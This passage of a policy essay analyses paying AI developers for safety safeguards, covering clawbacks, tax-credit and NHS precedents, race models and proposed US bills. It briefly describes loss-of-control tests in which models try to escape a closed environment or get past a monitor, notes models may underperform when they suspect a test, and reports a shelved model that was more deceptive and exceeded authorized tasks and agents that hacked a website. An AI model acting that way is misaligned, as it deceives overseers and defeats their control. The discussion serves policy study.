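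### Why loss of control is hardest to measure

Validation is weakest for loss of control, in which people can't stop an AI system from acting against their wishes. Testers can imitate a thief by hiring people with similar skills, but they have no comparable stand-in for a future AI system that is more capable than any they have studied.

Khan points out that loss of control has no accepted measurement, although it is one of the main dangers that OpenAI's proposed federal law would address. Under the proposal, a US government center would develop the measurement methods later with the companies whose models it evaluates. If payments depended on the results, those companies would help write the test that determined their own reward.

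Testers can simulate part of the danger by telling a model to escape from a closed environment or get past a monitor. They then count how often the safeguards stop it. This is better than waiting to see whether the model misbehaves, because every trial includes an attack on the safeguards. But the model might not try its hardest, especially if it suspects a test.

It is also unclear how far the result applies to later models. Engineers can measure wind speed, so they could predict the wind speeds at which Alabama's Gold houses would do better than its Roof houses. AI researchers have no comparable scale for predicting how much more capable a model must be to defeat the safeguards that contained the last one. A government could still pay for safeguards that contain today's models if it required a new test before paying for safeguards on the next model.

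## Should the money be taken back if the safeguard fails?

A government that pays for safeguards before any disaster has tested them will sometimes pay for one that fails. It could demand the money back after a failure, which is called a clawback, or recapture in tax law. Or it could withhold the money from the developer until the safeguard has lasted for a while.

| Arrangement | Who holds the money at first | What happens if the safeguard fails |
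|---|---|---|
| Clawback | The developer | The government bills the developer |
| Deferred payment | The government | The government cancels the remaining instalments |
| Escrow | A neutral third party, such as a bank | The third party returns the money to the government |
| Bond | The developer keeps its payment, but deposits its own money or has an insurer guarantee it | The government collects the bond |

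Escrow protects the developer from a government that changes its mind or runs short of money. A bond can be larger than the subsidy, so the developer can stand to lose more than it would under a clawback alone.

Clawback and deferred payment can put the same sum at risk. Suppose a developer earns $100 million for a safeguard that must last five years. The government could pay the full amount at once and reclaim $100 million if the safeguard fails in the first year, $80 million in the second, and so on down to $20 million in the fifth. Or it could pay $20 million at the end of each year that the safeguard survives. A failure in the third year costs the developer $60 million either way.

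But waiting is expensive for the developer. If it could earn 10 percent a year on its money elsewhere, those five instalments would be worth about $76 million to it at the start. A government that borrows at 4 percent would save $11 million by paying later, less than half of what the developer loses.

### Which failures deserve repayment?

A developer that lied to earn the payment should return all of it, even in the fifth year, because the public never got what it paid for. It should also pay a fine, because repayment alone would leave it with nothing to lose by lying. A developer that made an honest mistake in its claim should return the money but not pay a fine.

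A safeguard can also lapse. For example, a developer might limit how fast data can leave its network, collect the payment, and then remove the limit because it slows down its engineers. The public got some of the protection it paid for, so the developer should return only the share of the payment that covers the remaining years.

Sometimes a safeguard passes every test and researchers later find a way around it. If neither the developer nor the auditor could have known about the flaw, the government should stop further payments until the developer fixes it, but let the developer keep the earlier payments. A developer that had to return $80 million after finding a flaw would have a good reason to stop looking for flaws.

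The hardest case is an incident at a developer that met the standard. Suppose an auditor certifies that a developer can withstand criminal gangs, and then a foreign intelligence agency steals its model weights. The government paid for protection against gangs, and the theft doesn't show that this protection failed. One argument for repayment even then is that the developer knows its own weaknesses better than whoever wrote the standard, and the threat of repayment would give it a reason to fix the ones the standard missed.

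But the threat of repayment would also encourage the developer to hide a theft. If the harm were too public to hide, lawsuits would probably cost the developer far more than the subsidy, so repayment would add little. An incident should therefore lead to an investigation rather than automatic repayment. If an amateur stole the weights, for instance, investigators would have good reason to suspect that the developer had let a safeguard lapse or lied about it.

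### Two US tax credits

Under section 50 of the US tax code, as published on govinfo, a company must already return some or all of a tax credit for investing in equipment if the equipment stops qualifying within five years, for example because the company sells it. The company must return the whole credit if this happens in the first year, and the share falls by 20 percentage points each year after that. A company that claimed a $30 million credit for a solar farm and sold the farm in the third year would owe $18 million. It would owe nothing if it kept the farm but the panels performed badly.

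Congress has since added recapture rules based on what a company does later. The U.S. Code's *§ 50. Other special rules* now covers payments to prohibited foreign entities and certain expansions connected with advanced manufacturing facilities. A credit for AI safeguards could also depend on later conduct, such as keeping a certificate up to date.

The carbon storage credit, known as section 45Q, is closer to an outcome payment. Companies earn a set amount for each ton of carbon dioxide they capture and store underground or use in products. Stored gas can leak, so the government can take back, or "recapture", credits for carbon that escapes. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *IRS Implementation of the Carbon Oxide Sequestration Credit 45Q* (2024) argues that the three-year recapture period is too short, since companies can claim the credit for 12 years and the risks of storage last much longer.

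A more basic problem was that companies claimed credits without a required plan, approved by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), for monitoring the stored carbon. Senator Robert Menendez asked why the credits companies claimed didn't match the amounts of stored carbon they reported to the EPA. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (2020) then found that ten taxpayers had claimed more than $1 billion in credits from 2010 to 2019, 99.9 percent of the total. They had claimed $894 million of this without an approved plan, and the IRS had disallowed about $531 million of those claims.

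The companies had no approved way to prove that the carbon hadn't escaped, but this doesn't show that any did. The missing plans were easy to spot, because the EPA posts every approved plan on its website. But the IRS had no duty to tell the EPA who was claiming the credit, and its manual didn't suggest that examiners coordinate with EPA staff. Requiring each company to attach an approved plan to its tax return could have prevented much of the problem.

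A clawback also needs someone to keep monitoring after the government has paid. The EPA has proposed ending the reporting system that the carbon capture tax credit relied on. In response, the Treasury let companies have an independent engineer or geologist verify their storage for 2025, according to Baker Botts' *Treasury Establishes 45Q Carbon Capture Tax Credit Safe Harbor*. An AI program could avoid this problem by making each developer agree to fund inspections until the recapture period ends.

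Companies can now sell some energy credits, including the one for carbon capture, to unrelated taxpayers for cash. GAO's *Carbon Capture Tax Credit* (2026) warns that these sales create compliance challenges because they involve several parties. If Congress made an AI safety credit transferable, as Haykel has suggested, it would have to decide whether the buyer or the developer repays if the safeguard lapses. A buyer that bore this risk would want to inspect the safeguard first, but would pay less for the credit.

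### Hospitals that certified themselves

England's maternity incentive scheme combines a deposit with a clawback. NHS Resolution, which insures public hospitals in England against negligence claims, launched it in 2018. Each NHS trust, an organization that runs one or more hospitals, adds a 10 percent deposit to its usual maternity insurance contribution. A trust that declares it has completed ten safety actions, such as reviewing deaths and planning staffing levels, gets its deposit back and a share of the money left by trusts that fell short.

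At first, NHS Resolution didn't check that trusts met the requirements. Of the 132 that took part in the first year, 75 gave themselves ten out of ten, according to the BBC's *Shropshire baby deaths*. One was Shrewsbury and Telford, which received £963,391 only weeks before inspectors rated its services inadequate. The BBC revealed in December 2019 that the trust had qualified for the money. The following March, the chief executive said in the trust's *Maternity Incentive Scheme Statement* (2020) that it had reassessed its claim, had lacked sufficient evidence of full compliance and would repay the money.

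Seven trusts had to return £8.5 million in total for the first two years, according to The Independent's *Hospitals forced to repay millions* (2021). East Kent faced repaying £2.1 million of this. Derek Richford, whose grandson died after being born there, said the trust had completed only six of the ten actions, and had confirmed its incorrect figures when NHS Resolution asked it to check them.

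Leeds later had to repay £4,887,084 for two years of incorrect claims. NHS Resolution had asked the trust to re-examine its submissions because the Care Quality Commission, which inspects health services in England, had rated its maternity care inadequate. The BBC's *NHS trust wrongly claimed £5m for maternity care* reports that 24 trusts had to repay money over the first four years, 18 of them more than once. Some of the repeated errors may have come to light together, since NHS Resolution's current rules require it to check the previous year whenever it finds a false declaration. The penalty was still weak, because apart from bad publicity, a trust that got caught generally ended up no worse off than if it had told the truth.

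Under NHS Resolution's *Maternity (and perinatal) Incentive Scheme Year Six* (2024), a whistleblower or a critical inspection report can trigger a review covering up to three years. The trust first reviews its own evidence and can withdraw its claim. If it stands by the claim, two members of NHS Resolution's clinical team examine the evidence, which the trust must have kept exactly as its board saw it. A similar rule could require AI developers to keep a copy of the model and safeguards that the auditor tested. An auditor could then find out whether a safeguard had lapsed, had a flaw from the start or never worked as claimed.

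NHS Resolution can also give a trust money for improvements and deduct it from what the trust owes. Leeds received £2.1 million this way, equal to 43 percent of its repayment. Clark's *NHS Resolution Maternity Incentive Scheme report* describes concerns that the penalties could hurt trusts that were already short of money. A large AI developer would have a weaker case for this funding, because it can afford to fix its own safeguards.

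Withholding money is simpler than reclaiming it. NHS Resolution withheld rebates worth more than £1 million in total from three trusts that had wrongly declared compliance, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Trusts lose out on cash after safety ‘mis-declarations’*.

NHS Resolution now checks some declarations against national databases. Its *Maternity Incentive Scheme Evaluation* reports that the share of trusts completing all ten actions rose from 53 percent in the first year to 84 percent in the sixth. Over time, NHS Resolution also confirmed a larger share of the suspect declarations it reviewed. But it cut the detailed requirements from 155 to 84 in the sixth year, which may have made passing easier. The evaluation found no statistically significant link between compliance and rates of stillbirth or newborn death, which NHS Resolution attributes mainly to so many trusts complying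 that there was little variation to study. The checks have probably made the declarations more accurate, but it is unclear whether the actions saved lives.

### Recapture for unsafe AI

Narotzki describes a recapture rule, proposed by Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, that would make developers return tax benefits if their systems later caused significant safety failures. Developers would also pay a tax surcharge for preventable risks, such as deploying a system that causes foreseeable harm to critical infrastructure. The government would spend the money on independent safety research and better safety benchmarks.

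A clawback for every significant safety failure would be too broad, because it could apply to a developer that had met every requirement or to a flaw that nobody could have known about. The surcharge applies only to preventable risks, and the clawback could have a similar limit. The IRS may lack the expertise to judge AI safety, so a specialist agency could decide whether a safeguard had lapsed and leave the IRS to collect the money.

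To see how strong the incentive would be, suppose a developer receives a $100 million credit with the same recapture schedule as the investment credit. If the developer is careful, there is a 2 percent chance each year that someone discovers a failure that requires repayment. Cutting corners raises that chance to 10 percent. The developer repays at most once.

| Year | Share repaid | Expected repayment if careful | Expected repayment if it cuts corners |
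|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | $2.00 million | $10.00 million |
| 2 | 80% | $1.57 million | $7.20 million |
| 3 | 60% | $1.15 million | $4.86 million |
| 4 | 40% | $0.75 million | $2.92 million |
| 5 | 20% | $0.37 million | $1.31 million |
| Total | | $5.84 million | $26.29 million |

For example, a developer that cuts corners has a 90 percent chance of reaching the second year without a discovered failure. It then has a 10 percent chance of repaying $80 million, so its expected repayment for that year is $7.2 million (0.9 × 0.1 × $80 million).

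Cutting corners therefore adds about $20 million to the developer's expected repayment. If cutting corners saves more than that in staff, computing time or delays, the clawback won't prevent it. The deterrent also weakens each year. A developer that waited until the fifth year to cut corners would add only $1.6 million to its expected repayment that year.

If the full $100 million stayed reclaimable for all five years, the cost of cutting corners would rise from $20 million to $31 million. Keeping the declining schedule but adding a $100 million bond on the same terms would raise it to $41 million. But if the developer could hide half its failures, the cost under the declining schedule alone would fall to $11 million.

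### Hidden failures, bankruptcies and catastrophes

Like rewards for clean records, clawbacks give developers a reason to hide failures. Deferred payment and escrow don't solve this, because the developer could still lose the same amount. A bond makes it worse, because the developer could lose more.

A discount for developers that report their own lapses would discourage concealment. Suppose a safeguard lapses in the third year, when the developer would normally owe $60 million. If reporting the lapse reduced the bill to $15 million and getting caught concealing it raised the bill to $100 million, reporting would be cheaper on average whenever the chance of discovery was above 15 percent. The discount would also make it cheaper to let a safeguard lapse, so the government should offer it only to developers that quickly restore the safeguard.

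The government could also give competitors a reason to report lapses. NHS Resolution shares recovered money among the trusts that complied, so each of them gains when another gets caught. AI developers might hear about a rival's lapses from engineers who had worked there. Some developers would probably make weak accusations in the hope of a payout, so an auditor would have to investigate before any money changed hands.

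If a developer goes bankrupt, the government may recover little or nothing. The threat of a clawback also means little to a start-up that expects to run out of money anyway. Deferred payment and escrow avoid this problem, but the start-up may need the cash to build the safeguard. The government could pay the building costs up front and put the rest in escrow. It could also require the start-up to have an insurer guarantee repayment. The insurer would have a reason to inspect the safeguard, but a risky start-up might not be able to afford the premium. For a large, profitable developer, an ordinary clawback would usually be enough, because the IRS could add the repayment to its tax bill.

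None of these arrangements would come close to covering the damage from a catastrophe. A Lawfare article cites estimates of $125 billion for the damage from Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the cost of COVID-19 to the United States. A $100 million repayment would cover less than a tenth of 1 percent of Katrina's damage. A larger bond would help, but few developers could post one of $125 billion. The article instead proposes making frontier developers jointly liable for catastrophic damage that one of them can't pay for, which would also give them a reason to monitor one another. A clawback has the narrower purpose of stopping developers from keeping money for safeguards they don't maintain.

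Clawbacks also make a subsidy less attractive, but only slightly for a careful developer. In the example, such a developer would expect to repay about $6 million of its $100 million, while waiting for five yearly instalments would cost it $24 million. But it might fear that officials would blame it for failures it couldn't have prevented. If it put the yearly chance of repayment at 10 percent instead of 2 percent, it would value the credit at about $74 million instead of $94 million, and it might not apply. The government could reduce this fear by defining a lapse precisely and giving developers a right of appeal.

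## Why reward safety that could be required?

An outcome payment depends on an auditor who can tell whether a safeguard works, and with such an auditor the government could instead require the safeguard and fine developers that don't have it. In the earlier example of a $10 million safeguard, either a subsidy of a little over $4 million or a rule with a stiff enough fine would get the developer to install it, and society would gain the same amount. Taxpayers would bear about 40 percent of the cost under the subsidy, while the developer and its customers would bear all of it under the rule. Theory doesn't settle the choice, because in the race model by Trager and his colleagues, payments for reaching a safety threshold and penalties for missing it both beat input subsidies.

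### Are rewards easier to pass?

Arbel argued in April 2026 that rewards suited the politics of the time. Federal policymakers saw AI as a race with China, and mandates had little organized support. A senator can support a tax credit without arguing for restrictions on American companies.

The politics changed within months. In September, Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation, the group behind the 25 percent tax credit, also wanted more than incentives by then. In a letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other organizations called for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits, arguing that voluntary commitments reach only as far as companies allow.

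Support for mandates hasn't yet produced a federal law. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September. But Congress hasn't passed a safety tax credit either, and the states have moved further on requirements than on rewards. California, New York and Illinois have enacted rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier developers, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The political case for rewards was reasonable in April but is much weaker now.

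### Finding out what to require

Besides his political argument, Arbel argues that nobody yet knows enough about AI safety to write good mandates, and that rewards would help developers find out what works. His example is Volvo, which made the three-point seat belt standard in 1959 and let competitors copy it, nine years before US law required seat belts in new cars. Ford had offered belts for an extra $9 in 1956 and gained no competitive edge.

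No government paid Volvo, so its story is a better argument for letting one company find a good standard first than for a subsidy. The story ends with a law that applied to companies that thought safety didn't sell. Arbel would welcome that sequence, and he adds that once a practice becomes common, courts can treat it as "reasonable care", so a developer that ignored it would be more likely to lose a negligence case.

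Khan notes that OpenAI's proposed federal framework would require evaluations and audits before anyone has agreed on the methods or certified the assessors. The government's evaluator couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluator missed its deadline. A requirement like this might be law for years before it changed much.

Payments also require a good test, but the test's mistakes do less harm. Suppose a test wrongly fails one safe model in ten. If a $20 million payment depends on the result, a developer whose safe model fails loses $20 million. If permission to release the model depends on it, the developer may lose months of sales and its customers lose a useful product. A test could therefore be good enough to decide payments before it is good enough to decide which models can be released.

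Rewards can also encourage developers to go beyond a minimum. If the law requires a model to block 85 percent of attacks, a developer whose model blocks 86 percent has no legal reason to improve it, but a payment could make reaching 95 percent worthwhile. Developers also can't be required to invent a better defense. Arbel suggests letting labs patent safety methods on condition that they license them to everyone at modest royalties. Other developers, rather than taxpayers, would then pay to reward the invention.

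A developer that applies for a payment also has a reason to show an auditor its evidence, whereas one that fears a fine may show as little as the law allows. Payment won't always be enough, however. According to Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, OpenAI executives knew for weeks that a group of the company's AI agents had hacked a German website, and reportedly kept it quiet. A modest payment for openness would probably not have outweighed the bad publicity from disclosing the hack.

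Finally, Arbel hopes that rewards would strengthen the people inside each lab who already argue for safety. They may need the help. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that OpenAI fired three employees in the fall of 2026, and that one of them believed it was for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. A $20 million payment at stake would give safety staff a financial argument, but so would a fine of the same size.

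### The developer that says no

A company that pollutes a river normally has to stop or pay. With a safety subsidy, the public instead pays the company to limit a danger it creates and profits from. The subsidy also makes building frontier AI more profitable, which could attract more developers, while a safety requirement makes it less profitable.

The bigger practical problem is that a developer can turn down a reward. Suppose five careful developers each have a 0.2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe this year and a sixth has a 4 percent chance, for a total risk of about 5 percent. If a reward halves the risk at the first five but the sixth ignores it, the total falls only to about 4.5 percent. A rule that cut the sixth developer's risk to 1 percent and left the others unchanged would lower the total to about 2 percent.

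Similarly, Senator Adam Schiff welcomed the largest companies' calls for regulation but wrote that only legislation could require independent monitoring at every company (Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). A larger reward might tempt the sixth developer, but the government would have to offer the same amount to the other five.

### Would the reward be large enough?

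Frontier developers don't appear to publish their total safety spending. The nearest public figure is the 1 to 2 percent of computing power that OpenAI gave its safety team. A hypothetical developer that spends $400 million a year on work that qualifies for a 25 percent credit would receive $100 million a year.

That is little money to a leading developer. When Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, it sold about $81 billion of shares and ended the day worth roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The credit would equal about an eighth of 1 percent of the share sale. Even if investors expected the credit to continue forever and discounted it at 10 percent a year, it would add $1 billion, or about 0.06 percent, to the company's value.

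Delaying a release costs far more. Imagine that a developer has $60 billion in yearly revenue and expects a new model to add 20 percent, or $1 billion a month. If half of that remains after the cost of running the model, each month of delay costs $500 million. The $100 million credit would pay for six days of delay. This estimate excludes revenue lost from customers who switch to a rival during the delay and never return.

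Fines can also be too small. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, set a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to a summary by the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). The developer in this example would lose nearly $17 million for every day it waited, so it could release the model, pay the fine for a single violation and still make more money than by waiting. A regulator that could block the release wouldn't need fines that match the developer's profits.

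A small reward can still pay for a cheap safeguard that is almost worth installing already, such as the one with a $4 million gap. A $100 million credit could close 25 such gaps.

Society might reasonably pay far more. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the roughly $10 million at which US policymakers value a life. Avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is then worth $100,000 per person, or about $34 trillion for 340 million Americans. That is the value of removing the risk, but nobody knows how to buy its removal. The figure also doesn't determine who should pay, because it would justify a very expensive rule as readily as a very large subsidy.

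### The model OpenAI shelved

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October 2026. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks.

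OpenAI held back its model after a failed safety test without being paid to. If the government had been offering $50 million to any developer that did this, OpenAI would have collected the money for something it did for free. Suppose developers would hold back three of every four failing models anyway, and the payment persuades them to hold back the fourth. The government would spend $200 million to stop one release. It would also reward developers for training models that fail.

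One decision doesn't show that OpenAI would always act this way. Weeks earlier, it had released GPT-6 Astra, which was much harder to monitor than previous models and left some employees "deeply concerned", according to Irwin. The company was also under unusual pressure in September, and it might choose differently without that pressure. It had paused training of its most capable models, and it signed the White House Accord the day after news of the shelved model broke.

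OpenAI also had commercial reasons to wait, since customers don't want a model that deceives them or exceeds its instructions. The wait was short, because a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. The case is good evidence that a developer will sometimes give up a release without being paid, but it is little evidence of what a developer would do with a model that sells well, fails a test customers don't care about, and would take a year to fix while a rival catches up.

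### What extra money does to a race

Paying a developer for work it would have done anyway leaves it more money to spend on other things. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) shows why that could matter. In its model, companies race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. As in the model by Trager and his colleagues, each company divides its resources between getting ahead and staying safe. Spending more on safety also delays AGI. If the same total resources are split among more companies, more goes into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

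When there are more than a critical number of companies, they race to build AGI even though each expects it to do the company more harm than good. In a made-up example with two companies, winning is worth 50, but there is a 40 percent chance that AGI causes a catastrophe in which each company loses 100, no matter which one built the AGI.

1. If neither company races, each gets 0.
2. If one races alone, it expects 30 from the prize (60 percent of 50) and loses 40 from the danger, for a total of −10. The other gets −40.
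3. If both race and each has an even chance of winning, each expects 15 from the prize and loses 40, for a total of −25.

Each company would want to race if its rival did, but not otherwise. The government could pay each one slightly more than 15 to stay out. A rule that both companies trusted would keep them out without the payments.

In the Chicago model, giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on danger depends on how many companies are racing. When that number is below the critical number, extra resources can make AGI safer because companies can fund safety as well as speed, but above it they make AGI more dangerous. A safety payment that mostly rewards work developers would have done anyway works like extra resources, so it could also make AGI more dangerous when the number of companies is above the critical number. A payment that developers can earn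 only through additional safety work also changes how they divide their money, and the model's result on extra resources doesn't cover that case.

Nobody knows whether the industry is above or below the critical number. Some executives warn of catastrophe while spending billions on the race, as the model predicts for a crowded race, but the reason may be that they believe their own company is safer than its rivals.

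Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, according to UChicago Harris (2026). A subsidy open to every developer would support them without limiting their number, and might attract new entrants. In Dziuda's model, it would also help to have a public AI project that puts safety ahead of speed and ways for companies to commit credibly to caution, since their rivals should then slow down too.

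It also explains why companies might ask for rules that bind them. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. But companies that want common rules may not want strict ones. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged a bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He argued that the bill could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it already is.

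### What would three federal bills leave for a reward?

As of early December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI, none of them law. Representative Lori Trahan published a summary of her revised FRONTIER Act on November 19. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act, the only one with formal backing from both parties, is still a draft by Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three.

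| Bill | Who evaluates models | Approval before release | Binding federal safety standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organizations | Not required, but the government could block a dangerous model | No |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Required | Set through licensing |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government staff inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary could block a dangerous model | Yes |

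All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. It would add civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

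Like Illinois's audit law, any of these bills would leave little reason to pay large developers just for undergoing an evaluation. The FRONTIER Act would leave the most room for a reward. It would produce regular evaluations without setting a standard that models must meet, so a government could pay for good results without building its own system of verifiers. The July version also aimed its verification rules at "very large" developers, so payments could encourage smaller ones to undergo verification.

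Under the MONITOR Act, a reward could pay for safety beyond what a license requires. That would help only if the license tests were hard to game and developers weren't already doing more than the tests require.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months. A government could pay developers to comply sooner, much as California credits owners who replace equipment early. At $3 million a month, a developer that met the standards a year before the deadline would earn $36 million. Because the law would set the deadline, officials would only have to guess which developers would have complied early without the money.

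The draft SAFE AI Act would also let the government's AI testing center require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. Rewards would be a poor substitute for this power, because to get the same result the government would have to pay each leading developer perhaps $500 million a month to wait.
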